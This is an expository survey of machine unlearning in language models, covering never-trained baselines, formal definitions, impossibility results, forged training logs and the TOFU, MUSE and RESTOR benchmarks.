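# Never-Trained Models as the Baseline for Judging Machine Unlearning

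## What a never-trained baseline is and why unlearning is measured against one

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the effect of some training data from a model without retraining it from scratch. To judge whether an attempt worked, researchers usually compare the result with a never-trained baseline, a model that was never trained on that data. Papers also call this baseline an "oracle", a "gold standard" or a "reference". Researchers build it in several ways, which do not all support the same conclusions.

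A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that it uses to calculate a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in a stretch of text. Training runs the model on batches of text from a large collection, the corpus, and adjusts the weights after each batch to make the tokens that actually came next a little more probable. This lowers the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts those tokens. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes training, which reduces error on a finite set of examples, from learning, which reduces error on the wider population those examples came from. A document can therefore affect answers about things it never mentions, or have almost no effect if the model would learn the same things from the rest of the corpus.

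Data is hard to delete from a language model. A database stores a record in a row, so deleting the row removes the record. Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Routing for Unlearning* that a language model has no such row, because what it learned from a sentence is spread across its weights and mixed with everything else it learned. Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020) explain in *Descent-to-Delete* that deleting the source file may keep a user's data out of future models but doesn't change existing ones, from which an outsider can sometimes extract facts about individual training examples.

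Research on unlearning began with privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and a similar California law give people rights to have their data deleted, and *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) mentions social security numbers among the data that language models have memorized and might repeat. Copyright is another motive. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites lawsuits over training data and uses the Harry Potter books as a test case. A developer may also want to remove a whole body of dangerous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduces 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry as a harmless stand-in for such knowledge, and proposes unlearning that knowledge before a model's public release. Someone who wants a medical record deleted can point to the document,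 while someone who wants a model ignorant of bioweapons can only supply sample texts. Researchers disagree about whether one definition of unlearning should cover both requests.

### Why silence is not enough

Suppose a hospital removes a patient's record from a diagnostic model, and the model now replies "I don't know" to questions about the patient. The model may have lost the information, or it may have learned to decline. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) raises the second possibility as a basic difficulty in evaluating unlearning. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) lists the ways researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten material: rewording the question, asking in another language, training the model a little further, and even rounding the weights to save memory. Suppression is a change that hides knowledge but leaves it recoverable from the weights.

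A correct answer is just as hard to interpret. The same fact may appear in documents that nobody asked to delete, or the model may infer it from general patterns, and in either case a model that had never seen the record would also answer correctly. More forgetting is not always better, either. Lee and colleagues consider an attacker who wants to know whether a certain patient's record was in the training data. If the loss on that record is unusually low, the model probably trained on it, but if unlearning has pushed the loss abnormally high, that also reveals that the record was there. The loss should fall between these extremes, and a model trained without the record is needed to show where.

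### The definition by retraining

Neel and colleagues credit Cao and Yang (2015) with the term "machine unlearning" and Ginart and colleagues (2019) with the first definition that fits randomized training procedures. In the current form of that definition, D is the training data, F is the forget set, the part whose effect should be removed, and D∖F is the retain set. The training procedure A includes everything that turns data into a model, so A(D) is the original model and A(D∖F) is the retrained model. An unlearning procedure U starts from A(D) and should produce something that matches A(D∖F).

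In an example adapted from Triantafillou and colleagues, a set of labelled photographs includes one of a cat that someone has labelled "chair". Models trained with that photograph classify it as a chair, and models trained without it classify it as a cat, so unlearning it should change the answer from "chair" to "cat". Models classify an ordinary, correctly labelled photograph of a cat as a cat whether or not it was in the training data, so unlearning that photograph should not change the answer.

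The target for unlearning, A(D∖F), is a probability distribution over models. Training begins from random weights and takes the data in random order, so two runs on identical data give slightly different models. Unlearning is exact if U produces models with the same probabilities as retraining does. An unlearned model need not match any particular retrained model, since retrained models also differ from each other.

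Exact unlearning is seldom attainable, so Neel and colleagues adopted a tolerance from differential privacy, a branch of theory about how much a computation's output may depend on one person's data. U is an (ε, δ)-unlearning procedure if, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ S] + δ

Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S] + δ

For any property a model might have, let S be the set of models that have it. The chance that unlearning produces a model in S may be at most e^ε times the chance that retraining does, plus a small allowance δ, and the same limit applies with unlearning and retraining swapped. Suppose the property is "recites Alice's telephone number", with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001. If 2% of retrained models would recite the number, by luck or from another source, then between about 1.7% and 2.3% of unlearned models may do so. The allowance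 δ matters for rare events. If no retrained model would recite the number, the factor alone would allow no unlearned model to recite it, while δ allows up to one in a thousand to do so. When ε and δ are both zero, the condition becomes exact unlearning, as *The Unseen Threat* (2026) notes.

Requiring closeness for "every set S" is demanding when the models are complete sets of weights, and some versions of the definition relax it. Neel and colleagues distinguish between procedures whose entire stored state must be indistinguishable from the result of retraining and procedures for which only the published model must be. Yoon and colleagues allow any stated measure of distance, whether between weights or only between behaviours, as long as the comparison is with retraining. The shared goal is called retrain equivalence. According to *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024), most work on it tests for closeness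 by experiment and does not prove it.

### How the usual methods work

Retraining satisfies the definition by construction, but retraining a large model for every request takes far too much compute, so the usual methods alter the original model instead.

Gradient ascent reverses training to raise the model's loss on the forget set. Zhang and colleagues found that this soon makes the model produce gibberish. Their method, negative preference optimization (NPO), treats the forget set as examples of bad answers. It lowers each answer's probability relative to the original model, and this effect weakens as the answer becomes improbable.

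RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) acts on activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it reads. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) explains that training moves the activations on forget texts towards a random vector chosen beforehand. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced circuit breaking in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* to stop harmful outputs. This method turns the activations on forget texts until they are at right angles to the original ones, while a further term holds activations on harmless text in place.

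None of these objectives includes the retrained model. The consequence is clearest with gradient ascent. According to Zhang and colleagues' analysis, gradient ascent may at first bring the model closer to the retrained one, but it then overshoots because the loss doesn't specify where to stop. Only an outside comparison can show whether a method has produced a model close to the retrained one.

### Kinds of baseline

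*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) defines the goal as closeness to "a suitable retraining procedure" on the retain set, so the goal depends on which procedures count as suitable. Yoon and colleagues accept substitutes where full retraining isn't feasible, provided that a paper explains what the substitute approximates. Four kinds of substitute are common.

| Baseline | How to make it | Held constant | Not held constant |
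|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Repeat the whole training run without the forget set | Architecture, training recipe, all retained data | Random seed and data order; slightly less training, unless other text fills the gap |
| Retraining of the last stage only | Start from the same pretrained model and repeat the final training stage without the forget set | Pretrained weights, recipe and retained data of the last stage | Data order and number of steps in the last stage |
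| Earlier checkpoint | Take a copy of the model saved before the forget set arrived | Everything up to that moment, including the weights | Amount of training; the copy also lacks all retained data that came later |
| Topic-filtered corpus | Remove every document that a filter flags, then train from scratch | Architecture and, with care, the amount of text | Harmless text lost to the filter, target text that slipped through, replacement or repeated text |

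Retraining only the last stage takes little compute, but it gives a valid never-trained baseline only if the pretrained model encodes no information about the target. Maini and colleagues ensured this by using GPT-4 to generate profiles of 200 fictitious authors. They finetuned a pretrained model on all the profiles. To make their "gold standard", they finetuned the original pretrained model on every profile except those to be forgotten. If the target were a fact the model had already picked up from its pretraining data, the same method would produce a baseline that still encoded it.

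An earlier checkpoint has the opposite fault, since it may lack knowledge that the unlearned model should keep. If the original model was trained on a lot of unrelated text after the forget set, a good unlearned model should outperform the checkpoint on that text, so a difference between the two doesn't mean unlearning failed.

The classical baseline is trained without a specified list of documents, whereas a model filtered by topic lacks everything the corpus had on a subject, to the extent that the filter succeeds. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained such models, with 6.9 billion parameters, to keep them from learning material related to biological weapons. Their stricter filter discarded the 8.42% of pretraining documents that contained two or more terms from a blocklist. They preferred removing too much to removing too little, so the filter also discarded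 ordinary biology. The filtered models were trained on slightly more than one pass of their smaller corpus to match the unfiltered model's 550 billion tokens. The filtered and unfiltered models therefore share an architecture and amount of training, but their data differs by more than the dangerous topic.

### Three things to compare

If the two distributions over weights were close, unlearned and never-trained models would be about equally likely to produce any given test result. For example, the set S could be all models that relearn the topic within a hundred steps. But nobody retrains a large model often enough to estimate such a distribution, so in practice researchers compare a few models by their outputs, how fast they relearn the target, and their internal representations.

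A child adopted from Korea and raised in Sweden from an early age typically loses Korean altogether. A Swede who never heard Korean is the equivalent of a never-trained baseline for that child. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, reproduced this kind of language loss in speech-recognition models. For one of their language pairs, they trained a model on German, switched it abruptly to French, and compared it with a model trained only on French. They applied no unlearning method, and the German faded because the model was now being trained on French.

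Judged by their outputs, adult adoptees are like lifelong monolingual speakers of their new language, and they have no conscious memory of the old one. The speech model behaved the same way. It reached 93.6% accuracy on French, against 93.7% for the French-only model, while its accuracy on German fell to 25.9%, about what the German decoder scored on shuffled input (25.4%). *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for unlearned language models on a scale where 0 means that the probability of the right answer matches the never-trained model's and 1 means that it matches that of the model before unlearning.

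Results differ once relearning begins. Plantinga and colleagues cite studies in which Korean-born adoptees in Sweden and the Netherlands picked up Korean sound contrasts faster than people without early exposure. Their German-then-French model needed 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only model to get back to 70% accuracy in German. Part of that lead could have come from having learned any Germanic language, so they also trained a model on English and then French. The lead over this closer control was 12.8%, which suggests that most of the effect came from German itself. The same logic applies to a relearning test on an unlearned model. Any capable model can learn a topic it is taught, so only faster learning than the baseline suggests that some knowledge remained after unlearning. The timing of the measurement may matter too. *Early development of abstract language knowledge*, a 2017 paper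 on birth-language memory, mentions a study that found no difference in sound perception between Korean adoptees and other students after about two years of classes.

Internal representations can differ even when performance is the same. In *Past experience shapes ongoing neural patterns for language* (Pierce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), adoptees did a memory task in French quickly and accurately, but their brains drew on control regions that bilingual speakers also use. In an artificial network, researchers can inspect internal representations directly. Li and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the answers to hazardous questions from an unlearned model's activations. The probes did only slightly better than chance, but chance is a different baseline from a model that never saw the material.

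Comparing weights one by one would be pointless here, since models trained from different random starts arrange the same abilities differently. Plantinga and colleagues instead compared which of 500 German speech clips each model represents as similar to one another. On a scale where a French-only model scores zero, the German-then-French model's lowest layers kept an 8.3% resemblance to those of a German-only model. The English-then-French control scored 6.3%, and the error ranges overlapped, so the resemblance alone could not distinguish a memory of German from a general sensitivity to Germanic sounds. Exchanging layers with the French-only model gave firmer evidence, because the head start in relearning German shrank most when the exchange involved the lowest layers, where the resemblance had appeared.

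## What proofs say about matching a retrained model

How close an unlearned model can come to the retrained one depends on the information its unlearning method uses. Retraining uses the whole retain set, while the methods that need the least computation use only the forget set and the original model's weights. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) study these low-compute methods. They prove that if two linear models learned the same data in different orders, gradient ascent run for long enough cannot bring both to the same retrained target.

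### Two training orders and one target

Yu and colleagues call an unlearning method local if it uses only gradients computed on the forget set. A gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. Gradient ascent and NPO are both local. Local methods are attractive because they don't train on the retain set, so the compute they need doesn't grow with its size, which can reach trillions of tokens for a large language model.

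To measure retrain equivalence, they compare predictions on m test inputs:

d(θ_u, θ_r) = (1/m) Σ ‖Pred(θ_u, x_i) − Pred(θ_r, x_i)‖²

Here θ_u and θ_r are the weights of the unlearned and retrained models, and d is the average squared difference between the two models' predictions. Retrain equivalence holds if d is at most some tolerance ε. This is looser than the (ε, δ) definition because it compares the outputs of one pair of models rather than two probability distributions.

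Developers train language models in stages, for example on general text, then on examples of following instructions, then on examples of refusing harmful requests. Each stage starts from the previous stage's weights, so the order affects the result. The theorem uses a simple model with the same property, a linear regression with more weights than the data can determine. One copy trains on dataset A and then on dataset B, and the other on B and then on A. Each stage fits the model to the new data but penalizes changes from its previous weights. The two copies end with slightly different weights, and Δ₀ denotes the difference. If the data come from continuous distributions, Δ₀ is nonzero with probability 1.

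Both copies then undergo gradient ascent on the same forget set. Let X be a matrix with one row for each of the k forget examples, y their labels and η the step size. For squared error, one step of gradient ascent is

θ_t = θ_{t−1} + (2η/k) Xᵀ(Xθ_{t−1} − y)

Subtracting one copy's equation from the other's removes the labels, which are the same for both, and leaves

Δ_t = (I + M) Δ_{t−1}, with M = (2η/k) XᵀX

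After t steps the difference is therefore (I + M)^t Δ₀. M is positive along the combinations of weights that affect predictions on the forget examples, so each step multiplies the difference along them by more than one. M is zero along all other combinations, so the difference there stays the same. Yu and colleagues derive from this that the distance d between the two copies eventually exceeds a constant times (1 + ρ)^(2t), where ρ is an average of M's growth rates.

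For example, a model with a single weight w predicts w·x. The only forget example has x = 1 and y = 0, and η is 0.05, so each step multiplies w by 1.1. If one training order left w at 1.00 and the other left it at 1.01, the gap of 0.01 grows to 0.01 × 1.1⁵⁰, or about 1.17, after 50 steps. The retrained model has only one value of w, so at least one of the two copies must be more than 0.58 away from it.

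The same example shows a weakness in the argument. After 50 steps the two weights are about 117.4 and 118.6. If the retrained model has w = 1.3, both copies miss it by more than 116, and the gap between them is tiny compared with that error. Gradient ascent would overshoot like this from almost any starting weights. After only three steps, the weights are 1.331 and 1.344, both within 0.05 of the target. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees failure only after a number of steps that depends on the initial gap, the tolerance and ρ. Stopping early helps less when a model has many weights, because differences that don't affect the forget examples remain at every step. But it would take experiments to find out whether two models diverge in the first few steps, before gradient ascent has ruined both.

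### Experiments with language models

Yu and colleagues took five pretrained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and finetuned each in four stages. One stage taught the model to follow instructions, one taught it about TOFU's fictitious authors, and one taught it to solve maths problems step by step. The remaining stage trained it on 4,500 refusals of unsafe requests, which were the forget set. The refusal stage came first, second, third or last, while the other three stayed in the same order, giving four versions of each model. The researchers then applied the same unlearning run to every version, using gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO, a variant of NPO that drops the comparison with the original model.

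The forget score is the drop in the average log probability of the sentence "Sorry, I can not assist you" and 20 rephrasings of it. Higher scores mean more forgetting. After one pass through the forget set with gradient ascent, the scores were:

| Position of the refusal stage | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Llama 13B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.89 | 14.85 | 0.48 | 5.33 | 0.12 |
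| Second | 5.34 | 7.20 | 0.33 | 10.08 | 1.37 |
| Third | 6.35 | 8.22 | 0.62 | 8.14 | 2.70 |
| Last | 0.18 | 2.92 | 0.15 | 0.55 | −0.86 |

Unlearning used half the learning rate for the two largest models, so scores are comparable only within a column, where they vary widely. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, refusals even became more probable when the refusal stage had come last.

Yu and colleagues call this pattern the recency effect, meaning that a model unlearns most slowly what it has just learned. The version with the refusal stage last had the lowest score in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. Both exceptions were Qwen models with SimNPO. Side effects also depended on the order of the stages. Under gradient ascent, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on grade-school maths problems rose by about 6 percentage points when the refusal stage came first and fell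 by more than 22 when it came third.

Different starting points don't fully explain the divergence, because in the two smaller Llama models, versions that assigned almost the same probabilities before unlearning still diverged within a few steps. Random variation between runs is harder to exclude. Repeating the experiment with four random seeds on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gave confidence intervals that were narrow for the first few steps and wider later. The larger models required too much compute to run repeatedly, so a modest difference between two of their versions could be noise.

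The training order also affected how far forgetting spread. In a smaller experiment, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters learned three answers to each of 40 unsafe questions: a refusal and two differently worded openings of a compliant answer. Gradient ascent then targeted one of the compliant wordings. In four of the six possible training orders, only that wording became less likely. In the two orders where the model had learned the target wording first, the other compliant wording also became less likely.

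### Is there really one target?

The theorem assumes that both copies should end up at the same retrained model, but retraining repeats the original training procedure, including the order of the stages. If the forget set belongs to dataset A, the copy trained on A and then B and the copy trained on B and then A have different retrained counterparts, so some difference between the copies after unlearning would be correct. The theorem still holds for long runs, because the unlearned copies separate without limit while their retrained counterparts stay a fixed distance apart, but the contradiction disappears for short runs.

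The language-model experiments avoid this problem. Wherever the refusal stage came in training, removing it leaves the same three stages in the same order, so all four versions share one retrained counterpart, apart from random variation. But Yu and colleagues did not train that counterpart, so their results show that the four versions can't all be close to it, but not which was closest or how far off the others were.

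The paper concludes that an unlearning method can have at most two of three properties: working without knowledge of the training history, being local, and achieving retrain equivalence. The proof covers only gradient ascent on linear models, and the extension to NPO and SimNPO is based on the experiments. The proof also doesn't cover methods that use retained data, prepare for deletion during training, or rely on stronger access to the model or data.

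### What the forget set cannot supply

In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) give a newer proof that isn't limited to gradient ascent. It covers any method whose only inputs are the trained model and the forget set. They look for two datasets that produce the same trained model but different retrained ones.

The simplest case is a learner that receives numbers labelled positive or negative and returns the smallest one labelled positive as its threshold. Suppose one dataset has positives at 3, 5 and 9, and another has them at 3, 8 and 9. The learner returns 3 for both. If the contributor of the 3 asks for its deletion, retraining gives 5 on the first dataset and 8 on the second. A forget-only method receives the same model and the same request in both cases, so it must treat them identically and can't match retraining on both. The proof also requires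 the method to leave a model nearly unchanged when there is nothing to delete, because otherwise a method that always returned one fixed model would pass.

A learner can avoid this result by storing more information than it needs for prediction. Radić and colleagues calculate how much more for threshold learners. With 1,000 examples from a domain of 1,024,000 possible values, drawn from the data distribution used in the proof, the ordinary threshold carries 10 bits of information about the dataset. A model that supports exact deletion of up to 100 examples must carry at least 1,000 bits. This bound assumes that deletion must succeed for every dataset and every request, so it doesn't rule out success on an easy request. Large neural networks memorize some of their training data, but whether an unlearning method could use that information is an open question.

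An unlearning method can reach the retrained model if it has enough information about the retained data. *Loss is Not Behavior* (Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail, 2026) calculates exactly how far several methods end up from the retrained model in linear regression. A Newton step, which uses both the slope and the curvature of the loss on the retained data, reaches it exactly, because squared error is quadratic and the step goes straight to its lowest point. In neural networks the step is only approximate, and computing the curvature usually takes too much compute at large scale.

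Merely adding retained data to gradient ascent doesn't have this effect. The method GradDiff minimizes the loss on the retain set minus ρ times the loss on the forget set (this ρ is a setting, unrelated to the growth rate above). With ρ = 0 it is ordinary retraining. For a single forget example in linear regression, the distance from the retrained model's prediction on that example is

s/(1 − s) × e

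where e is the retrained model's own error on the example, and s is ρ times a measure of how unusual the example is compared with the retained data, divided by the size of the dataset. At s = 0.1 the unlearned model's prediction is off by about a tenth of e, at s = 0.5 by all of e, and at s = 0.9 by nine times e. Any ρ above zero causes a miss unless the retrained model already predicts the example perfectly. Stopping at the right loss is no cure either. When Zhao and colleagues ran several methods on handwritten digits until their forget-set loss matched the retrained model's, the methods' outputs still differed widely from each other and from the retrained model's.

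*Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) examines how retained data can be too similar to the forget set for a model's performance on the two to move in opposite directions. If the forget set is a random sample, the retrained model should do about as well on it as on any new data. With 1,000 examples, for instance, the chance that its accuracy on the forget set differs from its overall test accuracy by five percentage points or more is below 1.4%. A method that lowers accuracy on those examples therefore moves the model away from the retrained one. In logistic regression, the paper finds cases where combining ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set leaves the model further from the retrained one than before unlearning. For forget sets of certain sizes, stopping early doesn't help, because even the first step increases that distance.

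They also tested image classifiers, comparing 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained ones. Most settings either barely changed the model or badly damaged it. But for one forget set, some runs moved towards the retrained models without breaking the classifier, although removing 0.2% of the data this way took about a quarter as much compute as retraining.

Preparing for deletion during training is more reliable. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues cite a "rewind" method that has guarantees but needs either stored copies of earlier model states or heavy computation. Another scheme splits the training data into separate parts, trains one network on each and combines their answers, so a deletion requires retraining only one network. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes this scheme, though its main result concerns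 how an outsider could confirm that a deletion took place.

### Forged training records

Suppose a company says it has retrained its model without Alice's record. As evidence, it gives an auditor a training log that lists the minibatch (the small group of examples) used for each step and the weights saved after it. The auditor repeats each step from the listed weights and minibatch and checks that the result is close to the next weights in the log. The auditor has to allow small differences because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware.

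Thudi and colleagues show how a company can fake unlearning by altering its training log. A training step depends only on the average gradient of its minibatch. Suppose Alice's record is in a minibatch of three examples whose gradients for some weight are 2, 4 and 6. Their average is 4, the same as that of three other examples with gradients 3, 4 and 5. The company can replace the first minibatch with the second in the log without changing the weights at any step. If it does this wherever Alice's record appears, it has a plausible log of training without her, although it has neither retrained nor changed the model.

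Real models have far more than one weight, so a replacement must match many averages at once. The theorem works because averages over large groups vary little. If σ² is the total variance of a single example's update, the chance that a minibatch of b examples produces an update that differs from the mean by ε or more is at most σ²/(bε²). With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, this limit is 10% for minibatches of 1,000 and 0.1% for minibatches of 100,000. Once nearly all minibatches produce nearly the same update, one can replace another.

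The proof assumes that both datasets are independent samples from the same distribution, that each step averages over its minibatch, and that the auditor's tolerance is above zero. Its strongest version also assumes that the company can choose the minibatch size and collect new data indefinitely. Thudi and colleagues needed less than this in a small demonstration on a network that classifies handwritten digits. They forged individual steps by sampling random minibatches without the target example and keeping the best match. With minibatches of 1,000, the forged step ended about 10⁻⁶ from the logged weights.

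They conclude that nobody can prove deletion from weights alone, because training with or without the record may produce the same weights. In their view, unlearning is a property of the procedure that produced a model, so an auditor must check that the owner ran that procedure. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) uses forged logs for the opposite purpose, to dispute claims that a particular record was in the training data.

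The retrained model can still serve as a baseline despite this result. Thudi and colleagues count weights as obtainable if any sequence of minibatches leads to them, including one that a forger selected by hand. The (ε, δ) definition compares how probable outcomes are, and honest retraining might almost never select the forger's sequence. A researcher who controls both training runs can still compare an unlearned model with a retrained one, but forging matters when an auditor has only the owner's account of what happened.

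### How practical is forging?

Later work disputes how easily a forger could deceive a careful auditor. In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023) give conditions under which no other set of training examples could have produced a given training step. An auditor can check these conditions efficiently, and they held at every checkpoint sampled in the experiments. The argument concerns exact matches. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* that it assumes an auditor who accepts no error, which is realistic only with the original hardware, software and random seeds.

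Suliman and colleagues instead measured the error from honest recomputation. For the same kind of digit classifier, repeating a training step produced errors of about 10⁻⁸ on the same graphics processor and 10⁻⁷ on a different one, well below the earlier forgeries' error of 10⁻⁶. When a forger had to replace a whole minibatch, the errors were at least 10,000 times the largest honest errors at the two higher numerical precisions tested, and about 100 times at the lowest. Replacing one example in a large minibatch was easier, and at the lowest precision some forgeries had errors no larger than those from honest recomputation.

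Forgery was easiest when the model already had a low loss on the target example, because the example then contributes little to the update. It was hardest early in training, when the example still changed the weights substantially. A forger must replace every appearance of the example, including the early ones, so one step that is hard to forge can reveal that the log is forged.

Choosing the tolerance remains a problem. In one setting, an honest log made on one type of processor differed by 10⁻⁶ when recomputed on another, even with the software set to give repeatable results. An auditor who tolerates that much error will also accept forged logs with errors of that size.

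Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) show in *The Measure of Deception* that, under mild conditions, the fraction of all possible data points that could imitate a given one shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d−r)/2). Here ε is the tolerance, d is the number of values describing a data point and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. With d = 10 and r = 2, halving the tolerance cuts the bound to a sixteenth. They infer that a forger would need unusual data, which statistical tests could detect. This is compatible with the earlier theorem, which covers growing minibatches at a fixed tolerance rather than a shrinking tolerance. The result is less reassuring about a forger who recombines genuine training examples under a loose tolerance, since each example would look normal by itself.

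Two other proposals change what the auditor checks. *zkUnlearner* (2025) relies on zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to show that a computation was carried out correctly without revealing the data, and adds defences against two known forging attacks. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) argues that definitions based on a retrained model are generally impossible to audit. It tests for statistical independence instead, and proves that a model that passes this test and remains useful is also approximately close to a retrained one.

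Even a verified retraining run may not protect the deleted person. *Forget Unlearning* shows that people's records become linked when they decide whether to delete their data after seeing a published model. Suppose a model's answers reveal that Alice is in a medical dataset, so her relatives withdraw their own records. A model retrained without Alice also lacks her relatives' data, and their absence can reveal that she was in the dataset.

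## Benchmarks that plant known text and train a twin without it

Testing an unlearning method on text from a model's original pretraining data usually requires repeating the pretraining to get a never-trained baseline. Many researchers avoid this by planting text themselves. They invent text, or choose text published after the model's training ended, and train one copy of the model on data that includes it. A second copy, the twin, gets the same training without the planted text. The researchers then unlearn the planted text from the first copy and compare the result with the twin. They know where the planted facts came from and how often they appeared in the training data, so any correct answer the twin gives about them must be a guess or an inference.

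### Fictional authors

TOFU, the benchmark by Maini and colleagues, has 20 questions and answers for each of its 200 fictitious authors. The task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 authors, which means 40, 200 or 400 questions. The authors' details had to be ones a model couldn't guess, but when GPT-4 chose them freely, most authors were born between 1970 and 1980, and words such as "tides" and "shadows" recurred in their book titles. The researchers therefore fixed details such as birthplace, genre and parents' occupations beforehand, and took title keywords from a list of real books.

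To measure what a model knows about an author, they use the truth ratio. Each question comes with a paraphrase of the right answer and five wrong answers in the same form. For a question about Carmen Montenegro's genre, the paraphrase names historical fiction and one of the wrong answers names romance. The truth ratio is

R = (average of P(wrong answer)^(1/length)) / P(paraphrased right answer)^(1/length)

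The exponent turns the probability of a whole answer into an average per token, so that long answers don't score lower just for being long. If the average is 0.2 for the wrong answers and 0.4 for the right one, R is 0.5. If the model gives right and wrong answers similar averages, R is near 1. Maini and colleagues score a paraphrase because finetuning makes the exact wording of the training answer more probable than other wordings of the same fact.

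TOFU calculates the ratio R for every question in the forget set, once with the unlearned model and once with the twin. For each model, it draws a cumulative curve showing the share of questions with a ratio below any chosen value. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the curves using the largest vertical gap between them (*Temper-Then-Tilt*, 2026). A gap of 0.05 might mean that 50% of the twin's ratios and 55% of the unlearned model's are below 0.9. The test returns a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. TOFU's "forget quality" is this p-value, so higher is better.

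For n questions per model and a largest gap D, the p-value is approximately

p ≈ 2(e^(−nD²) − e^(−4nD²) + e^(−9nD²) − …)

With 400 questions and a gap of 0.05, nD² is 1 and p is about 0.70. Other cases work out as follows:

| Largest gap | p with 40 questions | p with 400 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | above 0.99 | 0.70 |
| 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

A low p-value is good evidence that the models differ, but a high one is weak evidence that they are the same, because the test may have missed a difference. A test with few questions detects only large differences. With 40 questions, even a gap of 0.30 gives a p-value above the usual threshold of 0.05. To show that two models are close, researchers would have to decide how large a gap they can accept and then show that the true gap is smaller.

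The test also ignores which question each ratio belongs to. Suppose the twin has ratios of 0.5 and 1.5 on two questions and the unlearned model has 1.5 and 0.5. Their curves are identical, although their ratios differ on both questions. The test also measures variation across questions, whereas the (ε, δ) definition concerns variation between training runs. Maini and colleagues considered a test from a 2023 unlearning competition that matches the definition more closely, but it required more than 500 copies of each model.

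Forget quality separates clear cases. The p-value on 400 questions was 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ for a model trained on all the authors and its twin, and 0.90 for two different models trained on the same authors. None of the four unlearning methods in the original experiments reached 0.05 on the 40-question version, where passing is easiest, even after ten passes through the forget set. With more authors to forget, some models scored well but were no longer usable. One model's answer to a question about an author's plans broke down into "running running running".

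TOFU is only in English and deletes everything about an author at once. *FAME* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) extends the design to 1,000 fictional actors in five languages. It can also test requests to delete single facts, such as a telephone number, while keeping the rest of the biography.

### Scores that reward silence

MUSE, by Lee and colleagues, uses real text. One of its two collections consists of BBC articles published after the release of the model that the researchers finetuned. The original model trains on 0.8 million tokens of articles to forget and 1.6 million tokens of articles to keep, and the twin trains only on the articles to keep.

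Of the four main scores, only the privacy score measures distance from the twin. It relies on an attack that tries to tell the forgotten articles from others that the model never saw. Let AUC be the chance that a random forgotten article looks less familiar to the model than a random unseen one. For the original model this is close to 0, and for the twin it is 0.47, or nearly a coin toss. The score is

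PrivLeak = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of twin) / AUC of twin

Zero is ideal. Large negative values mean that the articles still look familiar, and large positive values mean that they look suspiciously unfamiliar.

The two memorization scores are simply better when they are lower. For verbatim memorization, the model continues an article from its opening words, and the score measures how much of the wording overlaps with the real continuation. For knowledge memorization, the model answers questions about the article, and its answers get a score for overlap in the same way. The utility score applies the question test to the retained articles. The results on news included these:

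| Model | Verbatim | Knowledge | PrivLeak (%) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Twin | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent plus training on retained articles | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| NPO with a penalty for changing on retained articles | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | 45.4 |

The twin scores well above zero on both memorization tests because any sensible continuation of a news story shares some words with the real one. Gradient ascent gets a perfect zero on both because it destroys the model, which can't answer questions about the retained articles either. A method that matched the twin exactly would therefore score worse on these tests than gradient ascent.

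Comparing an unlearned model with its twin on only one property can miss damage to the model. On news, gradient ascent has a PrivLeak of 5.2%, the closest to zero of the eight methods and just outside the accepted range of −5% to 5%. If a model predicts all text badly, an attacker has little basis for singling out the forgotten articles, but the utility score shows the damage.

In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) designed a task that gives a model no credit for not answering. They took 1,051 facts about 50 famous people, falsified some of them, and had GPT-4 write 3,000 passages containing the falsehoods, for instance that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States. Training on these passages corrupted a model that had known the correct facts. The baseline is the model before this training, so after unlearning, the model should again answer that Mandela was born in South Africa.

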